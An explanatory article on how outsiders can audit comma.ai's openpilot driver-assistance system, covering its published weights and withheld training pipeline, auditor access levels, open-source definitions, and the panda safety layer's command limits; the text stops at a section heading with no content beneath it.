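# Auditing a proprietary driving model when only the software around it is open source

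## Which parts of a driving system are published and which are not

A driver-assistance system steers a car or controls its speed while a person stays at the wheel. At Level 2 of the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, the system does both at once, and the person must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Most of the software in such a system is conventional code, which a programmer can read to work out what it will do. But the part that determines where the car should go is increasingly a neural network, whose behavior is hard to work out by reading code. The network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights automatically by running the network on examples many times and adjusting each weight slightly until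 the outputs are close to the desired ones.

The driving model is the trained network that turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. The training pipeline is the data, labelling tools, simulator and code that produced the model's weights. A developer can publish any combination of the conventional code around the model, the weights and the pipeline, and that choice largely determines what an independent auditor can find out.

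openpilot, from the San Diego company comma.ai, is a good case to work through because its mix is an awkward one. The software runs on a $999 device with cameras and a computer, which owners mount on the windscreen and plug into the car's electronics. comma.ai counts more than 30,000 cars with one. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the first independent evaluation of openpilot, classed it as Level 2. US regulators opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people, as Lambert reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

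### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

kvynlim (2026), in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, traced the route an image takes through the code. The road-facing cameras, one narrow and one wide, deliver frames 20 times a second. A camera process converts the raw sensor data into an ordinary image format, and the device's graphics chip then warps and crops each view to the fixed size that the driving model expects.

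The driving model consists of two networks in separate files. The vision network (driving_vision.onnx) reduces the two views to 1,024 numbers that describe the scene. It also outputs lane lines, road edges and the positions of cars ahead. The policy network (driving_policy.onnx) takes the last two seconds of those descriptions, five per second, and its main outputs are a desired curvature and a desired acceleration. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so 0.002 per metre means an arc with a radius of 500 metres, and zero means a straight line.

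The code from there on is conventional. A controller runs 100 times a second, five times per camera frame, and converts the desired curvature into a steering torque or angle, depending on the car. Another process translates the commands into the message format for that make of car. The messages go to the panda, a separate microcontroller with a safety layer that blocks commands outside fixed limits. Permitted messages then travel over the CAN bus, the network connecting the car's own computers, to the carmaker's steering motor and brakes.

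The driving model doesn't always set the car's speed. In openpilot's Chill mode, a hand-written rule for following other cars sets it, using radar and the vision network's detection of the car ahead. The driving model's own gas and brake predictions can only limit acceleration in that mode. In Experimental mode the driving model sets the speed, including for traffic lights and stop signs, and the driver's cruise setting is only an upper bound. On some cars openpilot doesn't control speed at all. 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article on the company, describes cars on which openpilot only keeps the lane while the carmaker's adaptive cruise control handles following and braking. Investigators of a rear-end collision therefore have to establish what was controlling the speed before they examine the network.

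The neural network also does more of the work than it used to. In the version that Norden and colleagues studied, neural networks built up a picture of the surroundings and a separate planner computed the path. The planner used model-predictive control, which means that many times a second it searched for the sequence of commands that scored best on a written cost function, which anyone could read. comma.ai says in its release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026) that planning learned from a neural network replaced the hand-coded planners in version 0.10, in 2025, and kvynlim finds that the old planner is no longer used for steering in either mode. comma.ai also plans to move learned speed control from Experimental mode into Chill in version 1.0, according to its release post *openpilot 0.10* (2025). The repository can therefore stay as open as it was in 2019 while code that a person can read handles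 less of the driving.

### What comma.ai publishes

The README of *openpilot* carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software with almost no conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. kvynlim reviewed the components in March 2026 and found the following.

| Part | Public? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Camera handling, controllers, driver-monitoring logic, car interfaces | Yes | MIT licence |
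| Safety layer | Yes | C code in the companion repository opendbc, MIT licence |
| Weights of the driving model | Yes | Two ONNX files in the repository, MIT licence |
| Weights of the driver-monitoring network | Yes | One ONNX file, MIT licence |
| Software that runs the networks | Yes | tinygrad, a separate MIT-licensed project |
| Link to a conventional simulator | Yes | Connects openpilot to MetaDrive, an open driving simulator |
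| Learned simulator used in training | No | An earlier generation, commaVQ, is public |
| Training code and settings | No | Internal to comma.ai |
| Driving data | Small samples | 100,000 minutes of compressed video in commaVQ, among others |

The entry most likely to surprise readers is that the weights are published, but other evidence supports it. comma.ai's post on *openpilot 0.11* identifies the new driving model by the number of a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code repository. The project's automated tests also run the whole system in the MetaDrive simulator, from the model weights to the messages on the car's network, which they could not do without the weights.

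comma.ai has issued further versions since March, most recently 0.11.2 on 23 October 2026. Repeating the check for a given release is quick. The auditor notes the exact version the car was running, looks in the folder selfdrive/modeld/models for the ONNX files, and compares them with the files on the device. That comparison is worth the trouble because the licence allows forks, modified copies that other people maintain, and a fork can carry a different model.

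The public data is much smaller than the data used for training. comma.ai released 100,000 minutes of video in compressed form as commaVQ, about 4 per cent of the 2.5 million minutes used to train the current learned simulator. Another public dataset, comma2k19, contains 33 hours of driving on a California highway. Neither dataset would let an outsider rebuild the driving model.

### Three meanings of "closed"

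People call a driving model closed in quite different situations, and an auditor's options differ with each.

Withholding the weights has been the norm for self-driving systems, as the research group KE:SAI observed in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). Without the weights, an auditor can only drive the car, or feed it inputs and record the outputs. A network that runs in the car has to be stored there, so withholding the weights in practice means encrypting them or locking the hardware.

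Other developers release the weights but keep the training pipeline private. An auditor can then run the network on their own computer, millions of times if needed. They can also inspect its internal activity, alter that activity to see the effect, or train the network further on their own data. But they can't see the original training data or repeat the training with one thing changed. If the network behaves strangely, they can only guess how that behavior arose in training.

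Some developers publish all of their data, training code, weights and test results. An outsider with enough computing power can then train the model again from scratch and compare it with the published one.

openpilot belongs with the systems that ship weights and keep the pipeline, and it already did in 2019. Norden and colleagues wrote that its networks "are distributed in binary form", which is easy to misread as a statement that comma.ai withheld them. comma.ai did ship the networks. They came in a form that ran on an engine for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, tied closely to comma.ai's own device, and the study's team had to build a fork of openpilot before the system would run on an ordinary computer. Today's ONNX files are binary too. But ONNX is a common interchange format that standard machine-learning tools can open, and kvynlim reports that the networks now run on desktop graphics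 cards. The legal position and the convenience have both moved in the auditor's favour. Access to the pipeline hasn't moved at all.

It is hard to name a deployed driving system with open code but withheld weights, because companies that withhold their weights tend to withhold the code as well. It is still fair to say that only the software around openpilot's driving model is open source, if "source" has its usual meaning, the form in which a developer makes changes. Developers at comma.ai improve the driving by changing the data, the simulator or the training code and retraining the model, not by editing numbers in an ONNX file.

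### How recent openpilot models learn to drive

comma.ai's current method grew out of a failure. Its founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalled that the company's first idea was to collect recordings of human driving and train a network to predict the driver's action from the situation, f(Sₜ) → Aₜ, where Sₜ is the camera image at time t and Aₜ the steering angle. On a highway the result drove for perhaps ten seconds and then drifted to one side of the lane.

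A driving model's actions change what it sees next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off-centre, a position that human recordings seldom contain, so the next output is a little worse and the errors compound. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan, Hotz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to train the model on the consequences of its own actions, which is called on-policy training. This requires a simulator because it would be slow and dangerous on real roads.

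comma.ai's earlier simulator re-rendered real video. Software estimated the distance to each point in a recorded image and redrew the scene as if the camera had been a little further left or right. In the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) the team lists what went wrong with this. Other cars in the recording could not react. Reflections and night lighting came out badly, and the picture fell apart beyond about four metres of displacement. Worst for training, the flaws in the redrawn image depended on how far the simulated car had strayed, so the network could pick up the correct steering from the flaws and ignore the road. comma.ai calls this cheating.

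The same simulator could show only small changes in speed. comma.ai says this is why, before version 0.11, the driving models "did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway". An auditor with only the weights could have measured this fault, but its cause was in the pipeline.

openpilot 0.11 switched to a simulator that is itself a neural network, which comma.ai calls a world model. kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot* gives the release date as 17 March 2026. The world model has 2 billion parameters, and comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of unlabelled video from customers' cars. It generates the next frame from two seconds of past frames and a steering and acceleration action.

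The technique comes from image generators. In training, software takes a compressed frame o and blends it with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

o_τ = τ·ε + (1 − τ)·o

The network learns to work back from the blend towards the clean frame. To produce a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 15 steps. *openpilot 0.11* reports a speed of 12.2 frames per second on one graphics processor. Each second of driving takes five frames, so one second of computing produces about 2.4 seconds of simulated driving.

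A simulator for training must also supply the path the car should take at every moment. comma.ai does this with a method it calls future anchoring. The world model receives frames from later in the recording as well as past ones, so it has information about where the human driver ended up. If the simulated car has drifted half a metre to the left, the world model can generate images and a path that lead back to that point. An extra part of the network, the plan head, outputs the path and was trained on the paths that human drivers took.

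The small driving model then trains inside this generated world. As it drives, the world model produces the next images and a recommended action, and training pushes the driving model's output towards that action. The software adds disturbances, such as steering lag and pitch errors, so that the trained model will also work in a real car. New simulated drives use the latest saved copy of the driving model, which keeps the training data close to how the model currently drives.

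The world model provides both the simulated scenes and the standard of good driving, but its weights are not in the repository. Goff and colleagues stress that their models learned basic driving "without any engineered behaviors during training", so an auditor cannot expect to find a rule about stopped vehicles in the training code, published or not. The driving model learned about stopped vehicles from what the world model recommended when one appeared.

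It is also unclear from outside how well the new simulator resists cheating. comma.ai expects that a driving model smaller than its simulator won't cheat. The post backs the release with image-quality scores, tests of recovery after a deviation, and figures on how often users switch on Experimental mode. These are reasonable signs of progress but don't rule out shortcuts. kvynlim describes a further safeguard, a bottleneck that limits the information passing from the vision network to the policy network to about 700 bits. comma.ai's post, however, mentions bottlenecks only as a remedy that hand-coded simulators needed. Anyone with access to the pipeline could quickly check whether the current model was trained with one.

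### Why a developer would keep the pipeline

comma.ai's reasons are probably commercial for the most part. It sells a device and gives the software away, weights included, so a rival may lawfully put today's openpilot on cheaper hardware. The rival can't produce next year's model. That takes a fleet that sends back video and a place to train on it. kvynlim puts the company's cluster at about 450 graphics processors and 3 petabytes of storage, and Distill Intelligence's *Latest comma.ai News & Updates*, a digest of company announcements, mentions a $5 million data centre. Outsiders can't even agree on the basic tools: kvynlim has comma.ai training its models with tinygrad, while the digest lists PyTorch, a rival framework, among the data centre's software.

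Privacy is a second reason not to publish the data. By default the device logs the road cameras, GPS position and the car's internal messages, and it logs the driver-facing camera only if the owner opts in. Users can turn collection off, but those who leave it on grant comma.ai an "irrevocable, perpetual, worldwide right" to use the data, according to the *openpilot* README. That right doesn't settle whether the company may show strangers where its customers drove. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the training code or the world model's weights, though a model trained on private video can sometimes reproduce bits of it.

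### Driving models released with their weights

openpilot is no longer unusual in handing out weights, and some newer releases go much further. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 follows a similar pattern to openpilot's. By KE:SAI's account, NVIDIA released the weights and the code to run them, and kept back both the training recipe and the 80,000 hours of driving data.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released a simulator, the training code and the trained agents together in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*. The agents used no private driving data, because they learned entirely by driving against one another in synthetic towns. OpenGigaflow is only partly comparable to openpilot because it is a planner. It addresses how to move through traffic but not how to interpret camera images, and many of an openpilot auditor's questions would be about the latter.

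KE:SAI's own model works from a camera, and the group withholds none of the usual parts. It published the code, the weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the ones that failed. It trained the model on about 1,800 hours of public data, in under a day on a single machine with eight high-end graphics processors. The model beat Alpamayo 1 in AlpaSim, a driving simulator. All of the published results come from benchmarks, though, and benchmark scores don't show that a model is ready for a product in 30,000 cars.

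The release's published training recipe lets an auditor test what causes a fault. KE:SAI explains that driving models tend to rely too much on the car's own speed. In most recordings the best guess for the next moment is that the speed stays the same, so a network can score well by holding its speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The group therefore trained the network on perception first and added the speed input later. Anyone can undo that decision, retrain the model and measure how much later it brakes. An auditor can also measure late braking in openpilot, but can't rerun the training to find the cause.

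## Deciding what the audit must show and what access that takes

An auditor can't confirm that openpilot is safe until someone specifies the roads, how attentive the driver must be, and what the system is being compared with. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "this version brakes for stopped vehicles in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches", and decides in advance how much contrary evidence would justify rejecting it. The auditor needs both the presumption and this threshold to work out what access would supply that evidence.

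The presumption also determines who has the burden of proof. Critics have to produce failures if the auditor presumes that the system meets the claim, while comma.ai has to produce evidence of success if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. With little data, neither side can overturn the presumption, so the choice of presumption largely determines the result.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out definitions that later work on auditing often uses:

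- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and observe outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some of the network's internal activity.
- White-box access covers everything in the network: the weights, the internal activity, the gradients and the ability to train it further. A gradient gives the direction and amount by which an output would change if each input number or weight changed slightly.
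- De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any computation on the network but not copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer made and deployed the system: training data, methods, settings, documents and internal test results.

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, as openpilot shows. Anyone can have full white-box access to its driving model because the weights are public, but outsiders get only some of the outside-the-box material: the papers and release posts, some data samples, and test reports that comma.ai began publishing with *openpilot 0.9.9*. One report compares the vision network's outputs with the path a human driver took through a scene full of traffic cones.

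Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information. For openpilot, that category includes both the code that runs in the car, which is public, and the code that trained the model, which isn't, so it is clearer to treat the surrounding software separately.

"Grey-box" is also an unreliable label. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs and configuration but not the model's weights. An auditor who can read the software around a car's encrypted driving model would be in roughly that position. An audit report should therefore list the files and records the auditor had, rather than rely on a label like "grey-box".

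### Four claims

An audit might set out to show that no command beyond certain limits, such as a cap on steering torque, reaches the car. The safety layer enforces these limits whatever the driving model outputs, so the auditor needs that layer's code and a way to confirm that the device runs it. Access to the model itself would not help. The claim leaves out much of what people worry about, since a car can stay within every limit and still drive into a parked lorry.

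The claim that **the failure rate is below a stated number** is about outcomes, so an auditor can in principle test it with black-box access, without understanding the network. The auditor needs a definition of failure, a large amount of representative driving data, and the number of miles it covers. comma.ai holds most of that. According to the *openpilot Documentation*, devices upload driving data to the company's servers by default, and owners can view their own. The auditor would therefore probably need the company's cooperation.

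**The model has no hidden or systematic failure in some class of situations.** The US investigation concerns a claim of this kind. Lambert reported that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles, and that they killed three people and injured 11 others. Black-box tests can refute the claim, perhaps with one clear failure, but they can't confirm it, because without further assumptions a finite number of tests guarantees nothing about untested cases. White-box access lets the auditor search for failures systematically and look inside the network for signs of them. This usually can't confirm the claim either, though a formal proof covering every input in the class would, where one is feasible.

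**The developer has understood and removed the causes of a known failure.** To check this claim, the auditor needs to know how the model was developed. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined openpilot's network and asked what they could do if it did not stop at a red light, and how they would know whether it had detected the light. They wrote that they did not know the answer. They had the network's structure and could run and retrain it, but they had neither comma.ai's training pipeline nor most of its data.

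Chen and colleagues got around this by training their own version of the model. They used comma.ai's public dataset of 33 hours of highway driving, whereas the company said it had used a million minutes of video. Their copy predicted the human driver's path on that dataset slightly better than the original did. But its paths were much rougher, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 4.8 m/s³, compared with 2.2 m/s³ for openpilot's network. A rebuilt model has faults of its own, so an auditor can't use it to establish what caused a fault in the original.

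| Claim | Surrounding software | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command beyond certain limits reaches the car | Needed | Useful as a spot check | Not needed | Not needed |
| The failure rate is below a stated number | Helps to sort failures by cause | Needed, in large amounts | Not needed | Driving and crash records needed |
| No hidden or systematic failure in a class of situations | Shows what could override the model | Can refute, can't confirm | Needed, and still only partial | Helps in choosing where to look |
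| The causes of a known failure are understood and removed | Needed to rule out causes outside the network | Needed to reproduce the failure | Needed to locate it in the network | Needed to trace it to training and check the repair |
| **What outsiders have for openpilot** | **All of it** | **Full** | **Full** | **Fragments** |

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues gave five reasons why black-box access isn't enough for an audit, mostly with language models in mind. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living and writes as mathbabe, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that all five were wrong, though she accepted three of them as true and denied that they mattered. This suggests that the dispute is largely over what an audit is for.

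The first reason is that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A black-box auditor picks inputs by rule of thumb and misses failures that nobody imagined, such as backdoors, which are faults set off only by a particular trigger. Video makes this worse. The openpilot network that Chen and colleagues studied took in 393,216 numbers (12 × 128 × 256) at each step. It also kept a memory of earlier frames, so the same image could lead to different outputs depending on what came before it. Real road scenes make up only a tiny part of these possible inputs, and physics restricts how one frame can follow another, but the number left is still vast.

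O'Neil answers that she collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people, rather than inventing inputs. That works well for a hospital or an employer whose records show each decision and whom it affected. With openpilot, the company has most of the records. *Access Denied* (2025) describes how auditors struggle to get enough good data, which leaves them open to attacks on their methods and to corporate retaliation.

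A deeper problem is that when an auditor runs a new version of a driving model on an old recording, its steering can't change the next image, so small errors never build up as they would on a road. O'Neil's method can establish how a released version has driven, but the auditor needs a simulator or a test track to find out how the next one will drive.

Black-box access also hides a system's parts from the auditor. O'Neil agrees, and says that audits exist to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is the right priority for someone hit by a car. But the parts of a car with openpilot come from different companies. If the carmaker's cruise control was setting the speed, a tester who treats the whole car as one box will blame the driving model for the cruise control's late braking. The published code and separate network files let an openpilot auditor avoid this mistake, which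 is an argument for having them.

Casper and colleagues say that black-box results can mislead because they depend on how the auditor designed the inputs. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested openpilot. They measured how many points on the network's predicted path fell within half a metre of the path a human driver took. For the first 10 metres of road, the network scored 80 per cent on the highway dataset and 24 per cent on nuScenes, a public dataset of city streets. City streets are harder, but nuScenes also supplied only two usable frames a second, and the network was built for a much faster stream. An auditor who ran only the nuScenes test could have published a very poor score that was partly due to the test's low frame rate.

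Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues describe how a model that learns from recordings may slow down for a red light long before the light is visible. They suspected that the car's recorded motion revealed what the driver was about to do. Slowing early looks like skill when the model is scored against the driver's path. O'Neil holds that a system's reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good battery of tests, but a model with this flaw could consistently pass if every test used recordings. Adding tests in which the model actually drives should expose the flaw. Those are still black-box tests, so her position holds here if the battery includes them.

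Casper and colleagues also distrust explanations that an auditor builds from inputs and outputs alone, because such explanations often misidentify the cause. O'Neil goes further and calls explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense. In openpilot, for example, the vision network outputs lane lines, but *openpilot 0.11* notes that they are only for display and that the policy network doesn't use them. A correctly drawn lane on the screen is therefore no evidence that the car is steering by it. With white-box access, the auditor can test an explanation by altering the network's internal activity and seeing whether the steering changes.

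The remaining reason is that black-box tests help little with repairs. The main remedy they support is training on the examples the model failed, which can leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil says repairs aren't the auditor's job, and that an auditor paid to make them would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. This is a good argument for keeping the two jobs apart, but someone independent still has to check the repairs. If comma.ai releases a new model and says it now handles stopped vehicles, that check has to establish whether the company removed the cause or only fixed the failures on the examples it trained on.

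O'Neil's view works for a claim about failure rates, and driving suits it in one respect, because the harm is physical and usually leaves evidence in crash reports, damaged cars and logs. Harm from a biased or manipulative chatbot can easily go unrecorded. Her view works much less well for a claim about a class of situations, because outcome data on rare crashes arrives only after people have been hurt.

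Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access is also stronger for driving models than for language models. Pixels vary almost smoothly, so an auditor can shift an image slightly in the direction that a gradient indicates, which isn't possible with the separate words of a sentence. White-box methods dominate attacks on vision systems for that reason. An auditor using them on a driving model has to limit the search to changes that could occur on a road, such as glare or a sticker on a van. Otherwise the search will mostly find faint noise patterns that no camera is likely to record.

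Their argument for further training applies less well to a driving model. It is largely about drawing out dangerous knowledge that a chatbot has learned to withhold, and a network that outputs curvature and acceleration has no obvious equivalent. Further training can still help an auditor work out why a network scored poorly. When Chen and colleagues retrained openpilot's network on nuScenes data, its average error over the first 10 metres fell from 1.96 to 1.39 metres, so at least some of the poor score came from unfamiliar data.

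### Graded and supervised access

Work from 2025 and 2026 has sharpened the arguments on both sides of this dispute. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states Casper and colleagues' point about coverage mathematically. Suppose a model fails only under some hidden condition, and each test has a probability ε of meeting it. The chance that at least one of m tests meets it is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than mε. If the condition occurs in one scene in 100,000 and the auditor runs 10,000 random scenes, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none contains it. The paper proves that choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't overcome this limit, but that probing the network's internals can.

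The barrier matters less once the auditor suspects that a particular situation causes trouble. If the suspicion is about stopped vehicles on a highway, a tester can put one in every scene, which raises ε to 1. The barrier still matters for combinations that nobody has thought of, such as low sun on a wet road behind an empty car transporter.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of neural networks for electricity grids, considers the opposite case, in which a developer publishes the source code and training recipe but not the weights. An auditor can then test only an untrained network with random weights. To test what a network has learned, the auditor needs the trained weights, the exact preparation of the inputs and code that runs from end to end. The grid study used all three to compare a trained network with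 a random version of the same network, which showed whether training had reduced a fault or amplified it. openpilot supplies all three, so an outsider could do the same with its two networks.

An auditor can also check whether the tests catch a deliberately planted flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in medical prediction models and had an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, look for them using only queries. The experimenters first checked that flawed and clean versions returned answers in the same form, so only the predictions could reveal a flaw. The same approach is possible for openpilot because its weights are public. Someone could retrain a copy of the driving model to ignore stopped vans, then give it to the testers without telling them it had been altered. If the testers miss the flaw, a clean result on the real model is very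 weak evidence that it has no such flaws.

The most detailed scheme for grading access comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It is for companies that make general-purpose AI, and it leaves Waymo's self-driving cars out of scope. It has four levels:

| Level | Time | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access, some internal documents, statements about training, staff interviews |
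| 2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, records of past incidents |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access, and authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. openpilot doesn't fit on the scale because an outsider already has the model access of level 3, on an ordinary computer, but lacks the interviews and statements about training that come with level 1. The scale assumes that a company guards its weights most closely, but comma.ai releases its weights and keeps the pipeline private.

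Two other ideas in the scheme apply better to openpilot. The first is the abstraction error, Brundage and colleagues' term for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. Even a flawless review of openpilot's safety layer would become an abstraction error if someone cited it as a finding about how openpilot drives. The second is that findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. An openpilot audit should name the release, the driving mode and the make of car, and should lapse when comma.ai releases new model weights.

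Other proposals cover how to show an auditor secrets without releasing them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes de facto white-box access among its options. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests tiers of access based on the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential supervisory information. General auditors would read policies and records, while technical evaluators would work with the weights in a clean room with no outside network and no way to take data out. At comma.ai, the clean room would be for the world model, the training code and customers' video, since the driving model doesn't need one.

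How much access an auditor should ask for depends on what the audit must show. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and think access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that regulators apply to many systems can't be tailored to each one. This is reasonable for a routine check of failure rates, but much less so when the auditor must find out what caused a series of similar crashes.

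### When "open source" covers only part of a system

The software around openpilot's driving model is open source, but the model itself is not, by published criteria. People often miss this distinction and take "openpilot is open source" to mean that anyone can check how the car drives.

The Open Source Initiative's older definition of open-source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. When the Initiative turned to AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form was, according to its questions and answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The new definition requires three elements, and Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* reports broad agreement that these are the right ones. The table applies them to openpilot's driving model.

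| Required element | openpilot's driving model |
|---|---|
| Parameters, including the weights | Published under the MIT licence |
| Complete code used to train and run the system | Code to run it published, training code withheld |
| Data information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | Amount and general source of the video published, but not a full account of selection and filtering |

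The definition applies the same test to weights on their own, so "open source weights" must come with the training code and information about the training data. This makes openpilot's network files open weights but not open-source weights. They are easy to mistake for open source because they share a repository and a licence with the software.

comma.ai is hardly alone in this. The Decoder reported that Meta promoted its Llama language models as open although they failed the Open Source Initiative's criteria. NVIDIA markets Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version of its driving model, as open and offers it with a simulator and a dataset, yet KE:SAI found that the release of Alpamayo 1 had left out the training recipe. The word "open" on a product page doesn't tell an auditor which of the three elements they will get.

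Customers' privacy wouldn't prevent comma.ai from meeting the definition. A developer may withhold data that it can't share, provided that it describes where all of that data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. comma.ai could do that, and publish the training code, without releasing any more video.

Even then, an auditor would lack some of the evidence needed for the four claims. The definition covers the code for testing a model but not the developer's test results, crash records, or the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. comma.ai could show these to an auditor in confidence without making the driving model any more open source.

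## What the published code can prove about the car

An outsider can check one of the four claims, that no command beyond certain limits reaches the car, almost entirely from published code. Tracing commands backwards from the steering motor and brakes helps, because starting at the driving model will miss any other program that can send commands.

1. List every message that can make the car steer, accelerate or brake, and every program that can send one.
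2. Find the last component that can refuse such a message. Limits applied earlier are worth noting, but a bug or a modification further along can undo them.
3. Write out that component's rules in physical units, such as m/s², for the make of car under audit.
4. Run the component's tests and check which coding standard it follows. Then break a rule on purpose and see whether a test fails.
5. Confirm that the car carries the firmware that this source code produces.

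The first four steps need someone who can read C and Python, and the last needs the device itself. The result is a list of things the car will not do, whatever the driving model outputs.

### The last component that can refuse a command

In openpilot, the driving model's desired curvature and acceleration go through the controllers to carcontroller.py, which has a separate version for each brand and writes the messages for that car. Code at several points along the way limits the commands. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, in a 2024 copy, sets acceleration limits in the planner. The Toyota controller at that time limited acceleration to 1.5 m/s², although the safety layer allowed 2.0, and a comment in the code attributes the lower limit to tuning. An audit should report 2.0, because a developer can change a tuning value without touching the safety code.

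Programs other than the driving model can also send messages to the car. comma.ai's *opendbc* repository includes a small example program that lets someone drive the car with a joystick. Its messages pass through the panda, the same microcontroller that handles the driving model's messages. The panda's safety layer checks the content of each message but has no information about what produced it.

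Some commands come from the carmaker's own electronics. The wiring harness splits one of the car's internal networks and connects the panda between the two parts. The panda passes the carmaker's messages across but has to drop the ones that openpilot replaces, or the steering motor would receive conflicting commands. On Fords, for example, it drops the lane-keeping messages from the car's own camera. Openpilot's acceleration limits don't apply where the carmaker's cruise control still sets the speed.

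The carmaker's steering computer comes after the panda and can also block commands, because it has limits of its own. An early comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, relies on those limits when it tells developers to use only the messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance. The steering computer's code is closed, so the panda is the last component whose code an outsider can read. The carmaker's limits can only add to the panda's restrictions.

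A simulator can leave out the panda. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested openpilot in simulation, found that the panda's checks were missing, and added a replacement that blocked commands outside a set range. An auditor can avoid rewriting the checks, and the risk of getting them slightly wrong, by compiling the real safety code for an ordinary computer, as comma.ai's own tests do.

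### The rules and where the code enforces them

comma.ai's early post gave three principles. The driver must always be paying attention, the driver must be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The company's current *Safety* page lists only the last two as main safety requirements. It treats attention as something the system needs from the driver and describes driver monitoring as an aid to it.

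| Rule | Where the code enforces it | Does it depend on a neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| No control messages until the driver turns on cruise control | panda | No |
| The brake pedal or cancel button ends control | panda | No |
| Steering, acceleration and braking stay within limits | panda | No |
| The driver watches the road | Main device | Yes, the driver-monitoring network |

After powering up, the panda sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode for that car model. The variable controls_allowed then determines whether control messages may pass. Turning on cruise control sets it to true. Cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to false, and the panda then blocks the messages even if the main device keeps sending them. According to the early post, pressing the accelerator also cancelled control by default, though developers could switch that off.

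The limits differ between cars because the cars accept different kinds of command. The 2024 code contained these, among others:

- **Toyota:** acceleration up to 2.0 m/s² and braking up to 3.5 m/s².
- **General Motors:** steering torque up to 3 newton-metres, roughly the effect of hanging a 1.6 kg weight from the rim of the steering wheel.
- **Ford:** curvature up to 0.02 per metre, and above 10 m/s no more than 0.002 away from the curvature the car is actually driving.

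The braking figure comes from ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which comma.ai still cites. An auditor should look up the other numbers in the safety folder of the exact release installed in the car.

The Ford numbers show why the auditor should convert everything into physical units. Lateral acceleration is speed squared times curvature, so at 30 m/s (108 km/h) the curvature cap of 0.02 per metre would allow 18 m/s². That is nearly twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver, so the cap has no effect on a highway. The second limit, 0.002 per metre, is the useful one there because it corresponds to 1.8 m/s². But it is measured from the turn the car is already making, so it moves as the car turns, and the auditor also has to work out how fast the code lets the command grow.

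Driver monitoring, a different kind of safeguard, runs on the main device. A network processes images from the driver-facing camera, and conventional code decides when to warn the driver. The conventional code is easy to audit. In a 2026 release, for instance, comma.ai let drivers turn their heads further in the direction of a bend before an alert, which cut alerts by about 7 per cent. The network, like the driving model, is harder to audit because only its weights are public, not its training. comma.ai trained the latest version to recognise phone use with labels from a large vision-language model, and checked it against 1,000 hand-labelled images. The company also reports that phone use fell on 71 devices after the update. That is encouraging, but the devices were running development versions, so their owners may not be typical, and the company used the new network itself to measure phone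 use.

comma.ai is frank about the weaknesses. Its *Limitations* page warns that the monitoring can't always detect a tired or inattentive driver, and lists darkness, bright light and a face partly out of view among the things that can defeat it.

### The tests, the coding standard and the build in the car

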